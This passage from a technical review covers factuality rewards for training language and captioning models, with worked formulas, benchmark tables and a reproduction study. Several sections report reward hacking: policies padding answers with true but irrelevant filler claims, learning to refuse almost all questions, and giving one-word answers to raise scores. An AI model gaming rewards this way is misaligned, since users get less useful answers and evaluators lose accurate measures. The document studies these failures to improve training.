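Here D is the number of differences, W is the largest penalty for a single error, and the two E terms are the total penalties for the policy's caption and for the reference. If the judge finds four differences, with one serious error in the policy's caption and two in the reference, the policy earns 0.625, compared with 0.5 if the two captions were equally accurate. If the judge finds no differences, the reward is neutral, so the policy cannot earn the full reward by writing a caption too vague to contradict.

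This version kept omissions low. Another version, which penalised the policy's errors but not the reference's, steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions. These results call for some caution because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference captions, judged the training and graded the final test, although the test used human-written captions for comparison.

#### How much can a short reference catch?

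Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, provide a simple model of the gaps in a reference. Suppose a picture contains N facts and the reference mentions m of them. A false claim is caught only if it concerns something that the reference mentions. If both the false claims and the reference's facts are spread at random, the probability that k false claims all escape is:

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

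If the reference mentions 20 of 100 facts, a single false claim goes undetected 80% of the time, and three false claims all go undetected about 51% of the time. If the reference mentions 50 of the facts, all three go undetected 12% of the time.

Lu and colleagues prove that a shorter reference weakens the pressure towards accuracy without changing which caption would be best. This result depends on the randomness assumption, but people who write captions tend to mention the main subject and skip the background. A policy trained against such captions could learn to describe a dog correctly and still invent objects on a shelf behind it, because the reference would rarely expose those errors.

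Their reward model uses the reference to select what to check, but relies on the picture when the two disagree, so errors in the reference don't necessarily carry over to the reward. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to video. It gives reduced credit for true details that are missing from the reference, so the policy gains less by adding trivial observations.

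#### When nobody has written a reference

The policy in Sun and colleagues' project never receives the captions, so it can answer questions about any photograph after training. The augmented reward model needs a caption, so it cannot be used as designed for best-of-N sampling on a user's new photograph unless a person or another model describes the photograph first.

One solution is to have a model write the references. Lu and colleagues began with captions from an existing model, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against them, and used that policy to write better references for a second round. On one image-captioning test, the factuality score rose from 76.3 before training to 81.5 after the first round and 86.4 after the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.0. Coverage of the picture's contents also rose, from 71.3 to 74.2.

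The reward agreed with people's choices between captions only 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reference written by a model can also share the reward model's mistakes, particularly if both models were trained on similar data. When the picture and the reference conflict, favouring the picture helps only if the reward model interprets it correctly.

A detailed description can sometimes replace the visual input. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang and Gui (2024) gave a text-only model detailed video captions and had it score answers about the videos. Its scores agreed well with those of GPT-4V, which saw the video frames. But *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) found that a short caption without the image gave its judge too little to reason about.

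*CCCaption* (2026) describes another approach, which needs no reference caption. Its reward splits a caption into short claims and has a judge check each one against the picture. The resulting model scored 0.38 points higher than its starting model on a hallucination test. A model trained with CapRL's reward, which measures whether a text-only model can answer questions about the picture from the caption, scored 0.86 points lower than its own starting model. Both changes are small, and the starting models differed. Still, a caption can help answer many questions correctly and contain false details that none of the questions cover.

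## How are facts built into the reward for text answers?

Most systems for text check the claims in the answer. They split it into short statements, look for evidence on each one, and combine the verdicts into a factuality score. Many developers train the policy on this score instead of a preference score, which in some tests has cut the share of false claims by more than a third. Others add the factuality score to a preference score, or let the reward model search before it chooses between answers. Only systems that keep the preference score provide a direct test of whether factual checks can repair a reward model that favours convincing falsehoods.

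### From an answer to a score

A caption lists facts about a photograph before anyone asks a question. Nobody has written such a list for most text questions, so a checker has to find the evidence itself. FActScore, which Kang and colleagues used to label their training answers, and a newer checker called VeriScore both work in roughly four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "Its daytime surface reaches about 430 °C" becomes "Mercury's daytime surface reaches about 430 °C."
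2. The system retrieves evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia in FActScore's case and from Google Search in VeriScore's.
3. Another language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts. The simplest is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The Mercury answer to the question about the hottest planet makes about five claims. The first, that Mercury is the hottest planet, is false. The rest are true: Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, it gets nearly seven times as much sunlight as Earth, its surface reaches 430 °C, and that is hot enough to melt lead. Its precision is 80%. The Venus answer makes two claims, both true, so its precision is 100%. Precision ranks the two answers correctly, but it gives the false claim that answers the question no more weight than the remark about lead.

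Precision also gives a perfect score to an answer with a single safe claim. VeriScore's full formula, which Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use to test their models, therefore combines precision with a measure of detail:

P = F/T, R = min(F/K, 1), score = 2PR/(P + R)

Here F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. The choice of K can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a polished answer makes 10 claims, 7 of them supported, and a plain answer makes 4 claims, all supported. The plain answer scores higher if K is 5 or less, and the polished one does if K is 6 or more.

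Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography. VeriScore's original software takes about two minutes per answer, which is still too slow for a training run that has to score many thousands of answers. *EAVer* (2026) instead trains a single model to search for evidence and give the verdict.

### Ranking answers before training

The first projects avoided the delay by scoring a fixed set of answers in advance. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama models write 10 biographies of each person and 6 answers to each medical question. They used FActScore to give each answer a precision score and treated the more precise answer in every pair as the preferred one, so 10 biographies of one person gave 45 pairs without any human labels.

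The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. The method, called FactTune, had these effects on Llama 2 7B:

| | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
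| Medical answers | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training answers and to measure the result, so they also had people check answers from the older Llama 1. In the human checks, accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. On medical answers, the human checks showed a gain of 18 percentage points, which FActScore overstated as 27.

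FactTune's pairs don't indicate whether an answer is helpful. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary preference pairs and added factuality pairs for questions that call for facts. They trained Llama 2 70B and also used it to judge helpfulness. When they trained it on the ordinary pairs alone, the new version beat the old one in 73% of comparisons, but false claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

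Compared with training on the ordinary pairs alone, the full FLAME method reduced false claims to 28.5 and raised FActScore from 42.3% to 47.9%. It did not make answers less helpful, with a win rate of 51.2% against that version. The factuality pairs explain only part of the gain. When each change was tested alone, adding these pairs raised FActScore by 2.6 points, and replacing human-written example answers with the model's own on factual questions raised it by 4.0 points.

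Lin and colleagues made that change because of a surprising pilot result. They gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39% to 55%. They then trained the same model to prefer those answers to the ones it wrote without documents, and its score without documents fell to 24%. This is probably because, as Kang and colleagues found, training a model to state things it does not know teaches it to make things up. It therefore seems safer to give reference facts to the scorer than to include them in the text the policy learns to imitate.

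### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Once training has changed the policy, its answers no longer resemble those collected in advance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore checked answers during training. They ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time to check each answer to under five seconds. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

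The reward for an answer in the required format was:

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward has three terms. The first is precision, the share of the answer's claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model.

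The team added the relevance term after an early policy answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by saying that he practised immigration law and then listing many true facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores highly on both precision and detail.

#### Polished against plain

Return to the polished answer with 7 of 10 claims supported and the plain one with 4 of 4, and assume that they get the same mark for relevance. With the detail weight λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the rewards before that mark are:

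- Polished: 7/11 + 0.1 × log 8 = 0.636 + 0.208 = 0.844
- Plain: 4/5 + 0.1 × log 5 = 0.800 + 0.161 = 0.961

At λ = 0.1, the plain answer gets the higher reward. It leads by 0.164 on precision, while the polished answer leads by 0.470 times λ on detail, so the polished answer wins once λ exceeds about 0.35. Even if the relevance judge favoured only the polished answer because of its polish, a relevance weight of 0.1 would not reverse the result at λ = 0.1.

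The planet question is less reassuring because the two answers tie. The Mercury answer, with four of its five claims supported, scores 4/6, and the Venus answer, with both of its claims supported, scores 2/3. They tie because adding 1 to the denominator lowers a short answer's score more than a long one's. Any positive weight on detail then puts Mercury ahead, so Venus, the right answer, can win only through the relevance term.

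#### What the weights did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations of reward weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained version's answers were better than the original model's.

| Reward (weights) | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
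| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (detail 0.01, relevance 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (both 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with general truths that had little to do with the question. The paper's main model uses only precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero, but its answers still became more detailed. With the same starting model, DPO on precision-ranked pairs reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%.

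In the worked example, the plain answer scores higher with a detail weight of 0.1, but in training, raising the weight from zero to 0.1 lowered the win rate below 50% and increased unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer. The example has only two fixed answers, whereas a policy can change its answers to gain more reward. Adding one true claim raises the polished answer's precision term from 0.636 to 0.667, even if the claim is irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls this weakness "filler claims".

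No human checked the results, and a form of VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurements. The team used different models for the reward and the measurements, which makes it less likely that the policy only learned the quirks of one checker.

#### Other ways to discourage padding

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty ε for each claim, so the reward is F − εT. An answer that falls below a minimum standard for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness gets −1. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is greater than ε. The polished answer scores higher than the plain one when ε is below 0.5.

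When a medical model's reward is based on its error rate, padding an answer can raise the reward. An answer with three errors in ten claims has an error rate of 30%, and adding ten trivial true claims lowers it to 15% without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups similar claims so that repetition counts for less, and adds the resulting factuality penalty to a reward for the medical task. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses relevance more directly by listing the information each answer should cover and rewarding the policy for covering it.

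### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, do not check claims separately. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 if anything does. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the whole answer against eight passages for contradictions.

The team expected Binary RAR to be harder to exploit than a graded score. A change of style can alter how a checker splits an answer into claims, which can raise a graded score slightly without improving accuracy. Binary RAR gives no partial credit for such changes, and adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer that already passes does not increase its reward.

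The formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), supports part of this argument. All answers that pass get the same multiplier, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. But short answers pass more often. Suppose half of a policy's answers are short and pass 80% of the time, and half are long and pass 10% of the time. If training removed every failing answer and left the rest in proportion, 89% of the remaining answers would be short.

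In one experiment, the policy earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was too weak. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

The table compares the two example answers under each kind of reward, leaving out the relevance term.

| Reward | Polished (7 of 10) | Plain (4 of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| VeriScore formula, K = 5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
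| VeriScore formula, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, λ = 0.4 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| F − εT, ε = 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Binary RAR, documents contradict a claim | 0 | 1 |
| Binary RAR, documents contradict nothing | 1 | 1 |

As the last row shows, an unsupported claim lowers precision, but Binary RAR penalises a claim only if a document contradicts it. The web may contain nothing that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure person, so Binary RAR can miss it. The team discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so the policy trained mostly on questions with available evidence. The results may not carry over to subjects with little written about them.

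#### Fewer errors, more "I don't know"

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. The table compares Binary RAR with two other rewards, VeriScore and a language model's rating of overall quality. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness using a language-model judge.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
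| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate, which is further evidence that a general judge is a poor measure of accuracy. Both fact-based rewards greatly reduced errors, but only Binary RAR did so without making answers less helpful. However, the paper mentions no relevance term in its VeriScore reward, and that term kept Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' win rate above 50%. So the comparison does not show that Binary RAR is better than their full reward, which includes it.

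On short questions, the policy mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". PopQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from the paper's error rates and its accuracy figures for the questions the model attempted.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% |
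| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 1% → 28% |

The policy lost a few correct answers but avoided many wrong ones. When the researchers told it to make its best guess every time, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

An all-or-nothing score was not enough by itself. The team also tried giving 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, but style still affected this score, and training with it made answers less helpful. A 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same Qwen checker had a similar problem. The benefit seems to come from judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit. Results also depend on the starting model. When Luo and colleagues trained with VeriScore and Binary RAR for comparison with their own method, neither helped Qwen3-8B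 much, but both helped Llama 3.1 8B.

### Checking the steps of an argument

A policy that reasons before answering can reach a correct answer through a false statement. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of the reasoning against a set of Wikipedia passages. A sentence gets +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

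Suppose the reasoning has four sentences, and the passages support two and contradict one. The average is 0.25, and with a correct final answer the reward is 1.25. If the passages contradict all four sentences, a correct answer gets a reward of 0, while a wrong answer with four supported sentences gets 1.

The method, called FSPO, also adjusts training sentence by sentence. Normally, training makes all of an answer's words more likely if the answer's reward is above its group's average. FSPO makes the words of a contradicted sentence less likely even in an above-average answer, and the words of a supported sentence more likely even in a below-average one.

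Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 65.2% to 89.5%. The starting model had received no training as an assistant, so much of this improvement could have come from reinforcement learning of any kind. Ordinary training on the same data is a fairer comparison, and FSPO did better than it on both mathematics and a test of recognising false answers. FSPO also did better than a version that used the combined reward without the sentence-by-sentence adjustment.

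FSPO only works for tasks where developers already have the answer and relevant passages for every factual question. Luo and colleagues use claim checks differently, to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. They have GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, then train the model to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore from 65.6 to 69.1 on five sets of questions.

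### Adding a fact check to a preference score

FactTune, Binary RAR and FSPO replace the preference score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues keep a small element of preference in their relevance term, but it comes from a general language model. FLAME combines preference and factuality, but its preference judgements also come from a language model. These studies show that a policy can learn from fact checks, but not what happens when a reward model trained on human choices prefers a polished falsehood that fails a fact check.

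Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system that can answer this. It adds the score from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to the results of separate checks:

reward = λ · preference score + Σ wᵢ · checkᵢ

A language model first selects the checks that the question needs. One check tests whether the answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The other tests facts, but only where two answers differ. In the planets example, it would check which planet is hottest and skip any claim that both answers make. The fact check then gathers evidence and gives each answer a factuality score from 0 to 1.

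All the weights were 1, which limits how large a preference the fact check can overturn. If the reward model scores Mercury 2.3 and Venus 0.8, a perfect fact check adds 1 to Venus's score and leaves Mercury ahead by 0.5. Doubling the weight of the check would put Venus ahead. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The most relevant test uses RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. ArmoRM alone chose the correct answer in 34.6% of them. Adding checks by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini raised this to 60.2%. Accuracy on the normal pairs also rose, from 76.7% to 86.0%.

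The improvement came from looking closely at the factual differences, not simply from using GPT-4o mini as the judge. On its own, GPT-4o mini got only 15.0% of the hard pairs right. When the researchers replaced the fact check with a single direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy across the normal and hard pairs fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, about the same as ArmoRM alone. Replacing the instruction check in the same way did not reduce accuracy.

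The evidence behind these figures came from GPT-4o mini's memory, so the checker will miss any error that is also in that memory. Giving the checker Google Search instead lowered accuracy slightly on the hard pairs, to 59.7%, and more on a separate test of knowledge, from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant material.

The team then used the scores to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, this time using Llama 3 8B to check facts. The table shows results on trivia questions, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10.

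| Source of the training pairs | Trivia | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM alone | 51.6 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM with checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 6.1 |

Training on the preference score alone made the policy worse at trivia, and adding the checks removed that loss without lowering the quality of conversation. This version also included the instruction check, so the fact check may not account for all of the recovery.

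### Reward models that search

A reward model can also look things up before judging answers. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) was an early attempt, but the answers in its training data averaged only about 49 tokens. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a reward model to compare answers about ten times as long. It sees both answers, chooses what to search for, reads the results, and can search again before picking the better answer. During training, it received a reward for a correct choice and an extra reward for using suitable tools, but the extra reward applied only when the choice was correct.

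The team needed no human labels for its 27,000 training pairs. A language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without it, and the answer written with the document counted as better. On new pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the answer written with the document 91.3% of the time. A similar model trained on the same pairs without tools did so 68.0% of the time.

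OpenReward's advantage was much smaller on two established benchmarks that the team had not built, where it averaged 78.5% and a reasoning reward model of the same size without search averaged 78.1%. In the team's own pairs, a search may find the document that the better answer was based on, so the reward model could do well by picking the answer that resembles that document. A convincing falsehood written by someone who had read the document would be a harder test.

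Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave general language-model judges a fact checker that uses web search. When no tool seems useful for a question, their system uses the ordinary judge. For the main test of factual answers, GPT-4o mini wrote pairs of long answers, and the researchers planted errors in one answer from each pair.

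| Judge | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

Human raters who did not declare a tie chose the accurate answer about 77% of the time. The detailed prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two, gained 15 points on its own, nearly as much as the checker added to the simple prompt. So a good judge may gain little from search when the errors concern things it already knows. Malik and colleagues found that planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones, so the test may understate how useful search is for mistakes the judge would also make.

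Searching the web to score every answer takes extra time and compute, but developers can do the searching earlier, when they label the training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained its reward model partly on preference labels from language models with web search. The finished model scores answers without searching, so it is as fast as any other reward model of its size. It can apply what it learned from those labels, but it cannot look up new claims.

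## Do factuality rewards hold up under independent testing?

Gains in independent tests have so far been much smaller than the original papers reported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Pratuat Amatya and three co-authors tried to reproduce five methods and could not reproduce any of them in full. When they applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter model, none made it substantially more factual. They used far less training for some methods than the original developers had, so their results are better evidence of flaws in the rewards and the scoring than of what the methods can do at full scale.

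### Repeating the original experiments

Two of the methods are FLAME and the reward designed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other three are:

- FactAlign uses a claim checker to label whole answers, and each sentence in them, as desirable or undesirable, then trains the policy on those labels.
- KnowRL uses questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. Smaller terms reward the right format and true statements in the reasoning.
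- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes the estimate into the prompt, and rewards the model for answering or refusing accordingly.

The team first followed each paper's own set-up as closely as the released materials allowed.

| Measurement | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography accuracy | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
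| FactAlign, change in factuality score after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims in biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, average gain without its retrieval stage | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In independent testing, FLAME made biographies more accurate than ordinary preference training did, but its answers became less helpful, contrary to the original paper's claim. FLAME's reward models were not public, so the testers used substitutes. They also used a newer judge, and either change could explain the difference.

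FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model, although an attempt to retrain with the same method failed. The released model scored 2.7 points higher, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The retraining used a smaller model and left out the general preference data that the original recipe mixes in. In the original paper, a version trained without that data also got slightly worse, so the method seems to depend on it.

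KnowRL's numbers match the published ones, but they are misleading because the score ignores refusals. The released model refused 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% for its starting model. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but the score rose from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35).

### The same model for every method

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and gave all the versions the same tests. For long answers, the team used about 490 requests for biographies and 250 other factual instructions, and VeriScore rated the responses against web search results. For short answers, it used TruthfulQA and 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

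In the table, "supported and relevant" leaves out supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the request. The SimpleQA column is calculated from the published rates of correct answers and refusals.

| Version | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported and relevant | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% | 15% |
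| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% | 12% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% | 16% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% | 15% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 53% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% | 95% |

Only two improvements in the main results were statistically significant. One was FAITH's 37.2% for supported and relevant claims in biographies. But its biographies were one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, so a reader would learn almost nothing from them.

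The other was FactGRPO's score on biographies when the team combined precision with detail and counted only relevant claims. It rose from 0.325 to 0.342. The team had set K, the expected number of correct claims, at 20. With K at 23, the gain was no longer significant.

FLAME gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA because it declined more questions, while its share of correct answers hardly changed. FactGRPO and FAITH declined fewer questions, and most of their extra answers were wrong. The starting model declined 81% of the questions, FactGRPO declined 41%, and FAITH declined none.

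The rewards probably did not cause these large changes. FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH all fine-tune the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and FLAME does so before its preference training. After this fine-tuning alone, FactGRPO scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH scored 16.5%. The later training with rewards or preference pairs changed accuracy on short answers by at most 0.7 percentage points and had no significant effects on long answers.

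### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

#### Filler claims

FactGRPO's main term is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. Filler claims, which are true but do not address the question, raise this term. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, the term is 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten filler claims raises it to 18/21, or 0.86, while both errors remain. Correcting one of the errors instead would raise it only to 9/11, or 0.82.

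The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which is too little to prevent this. If the original answer gets the 0.1 and the padded one doesn't, the original scores 0.83 in total, still less than the padded answer's 0.86. Seven filler claims would be enough to make up for the lost 0.1.

The filler can also make a wrong answer more impressive, and so more convincing. Ten more true facts about Mercury would raise the Mercury answer's score from 0.67, where it ties with the Venus answer, to 0.88, even though its conclusion would still be wrong.

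In one of Amatya and colleagues' examples, the trained model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reward's main term gave this answer 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Both answers came from a first run without the relevance term, but the model behaved much the same in a second run with the full reward.

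These examples show that filler earns reward, but not that training taught the model to produce it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. FactGRPO's biographies averaged 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the starting model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide better evidence that policies learn to pad. They trained on precision alone for much longer, which produced less relevant answers.

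Other teams have found similar weaknesses. *Baichuan-M3* calls the medical version "redundancy-induced dilution". *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that when models answer from supplied documents, rewarding them for staying faithful to those documents encourages copying. Common defences only led the models to cheat in another way. The paper also removes trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone. This check could catch "Garden designers design gardens", but probably not an accurate birthplace for the wrong singer.

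*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that each part of an answer must be both correct and necessary. A list of what the answer should cover determines which parts are necessary. If the reward were the share of claims that met both conditions, adding ten filler claims to the example would lower it from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 20. Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, also avoids rewarding filler, because filler cannot make up for an error.

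#### Refusals and one-word answers

KnowRL's scoring encourages models to refuse questions. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. A refusal always scores 1, so attempting a question scores higher on average only when p is above two-thirds. In four of the team's KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In a fifth run, which used both the preliminary examples and the lower learning rate described in the paper, the model refused only 0.2%. The incentive was the same in all five runs, so whether a model learns to exploit it can depend on details of the training.

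Some refusals are desirable, because a model that declines to answer a question cannot mislead anyone about it. But if a score excludes refusals, readers cannot tell from it whether a model has learned more or has stopped answering.

KnowRL's factuality term did not work on requests for long answers, because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and an open-ended request has no such title. The format term gave no useful signal either, because the model never produced the expected tags. Only the correct-or-wrong verdict was still informative. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the starting model's, and a smaller share of them were supported.

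FAITH's very short answers probably came from its example answers, which are only a few words long. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after the model was trained to imitate these examples, and stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. FAITH's reward model also learned from labels that count a fragment of the right answer as correct, but the team could not show that this made it prefer short answers.

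Finally, the team scored every version's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the starting model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own answers. FactGRPO's answers scored highest on FactGRPO's reward, but only because all the others failed its format check.

### How reliable are the factuality scores?

Automatic checkers supply many of these rewards and also measure the results, so their mistakes affect both training and evaluation. Amatya and colleagues found that several scoring choices changed the results more than the training methods did.

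Excluding FAITH, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other long answers. VeriScore also counted repeated claims separately. In one biography, it counted the statement that the subject was "a community leader" and then counted it again as "an community leader". When the team ran the claim-splitting step twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

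The evidence source had an even larger effect. VeriScore marks a claim as unsupported if its search finds no evidence, so a true but poorly documented claim counts the same as a false one. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the starting model's precision fell from 35% to 14%.

FactGRPO scored slightly below the starting model when the evidence came from the web, but significantly above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result favours the method in a way the main comparison does not show, although it may only mean that FactGRPO's biographies stay closer to what Wikipedia covers.

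The combined score for precision and detail is sensitive to K. On the same biographies, the starting model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. Short-answer tests are sensitive to the choice of judge. Replacing the GPT-4o judge with an open model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, though FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses under both judges.

#### What people found when they checked the checker

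Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. For each claim, they saw up to ten web search results and judged only whether those results supported the claim. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore's labels matched theirs on 84% of those.

| Automatic label | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
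| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore was therefore very reliable when it accepted a claim, but about a third of the claims it rejected had support. If these rates applied to the starting model's biographies, true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because it draws on a sample that mixed six models and two kinds of request, and it leaves out claims on which the researchers disagreed. Even 57% could be too low, since the researchers could not count a true claim as supported if the search had found no evidence for it.

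The relevance filter also removed too much. The researchers judged 45% of the discarded claims relevant, so the automatic figures probably overstate how common filler is.

During training, wrongly rejecting true claims could bias the policy towards well-documented subjects, where a search is more likely to find support.

### How fair was the test?

The shared test used small adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. The team trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

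The training budgets were a bigger limitation. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, on two or three graphics processors instead of 40. Its reward rose by only 0.014, and the team had predicted that the gain would be far below the published one. Supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the other long answers, compared with about 20 in the original paper. This does not show that the full method fails, because the policy had hardly begun to respond to the reward.

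The shared test also used a weakened version of FLAME. The method relies on the model imitating its own answers to factual questions, but the team reused answers written by Llama 2 70B, a larger model.

The team contacted the developers of all five methods about discrepancies between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the paper was written. They supplied missing data for FAITH's final stage, which retrieves evidence, and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files. The data arrived too late for the experiments, so the team never tested the full system. The original FAITH paper reports an average gain of about 10 points for that system.

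#### An outside test of Binary RAR

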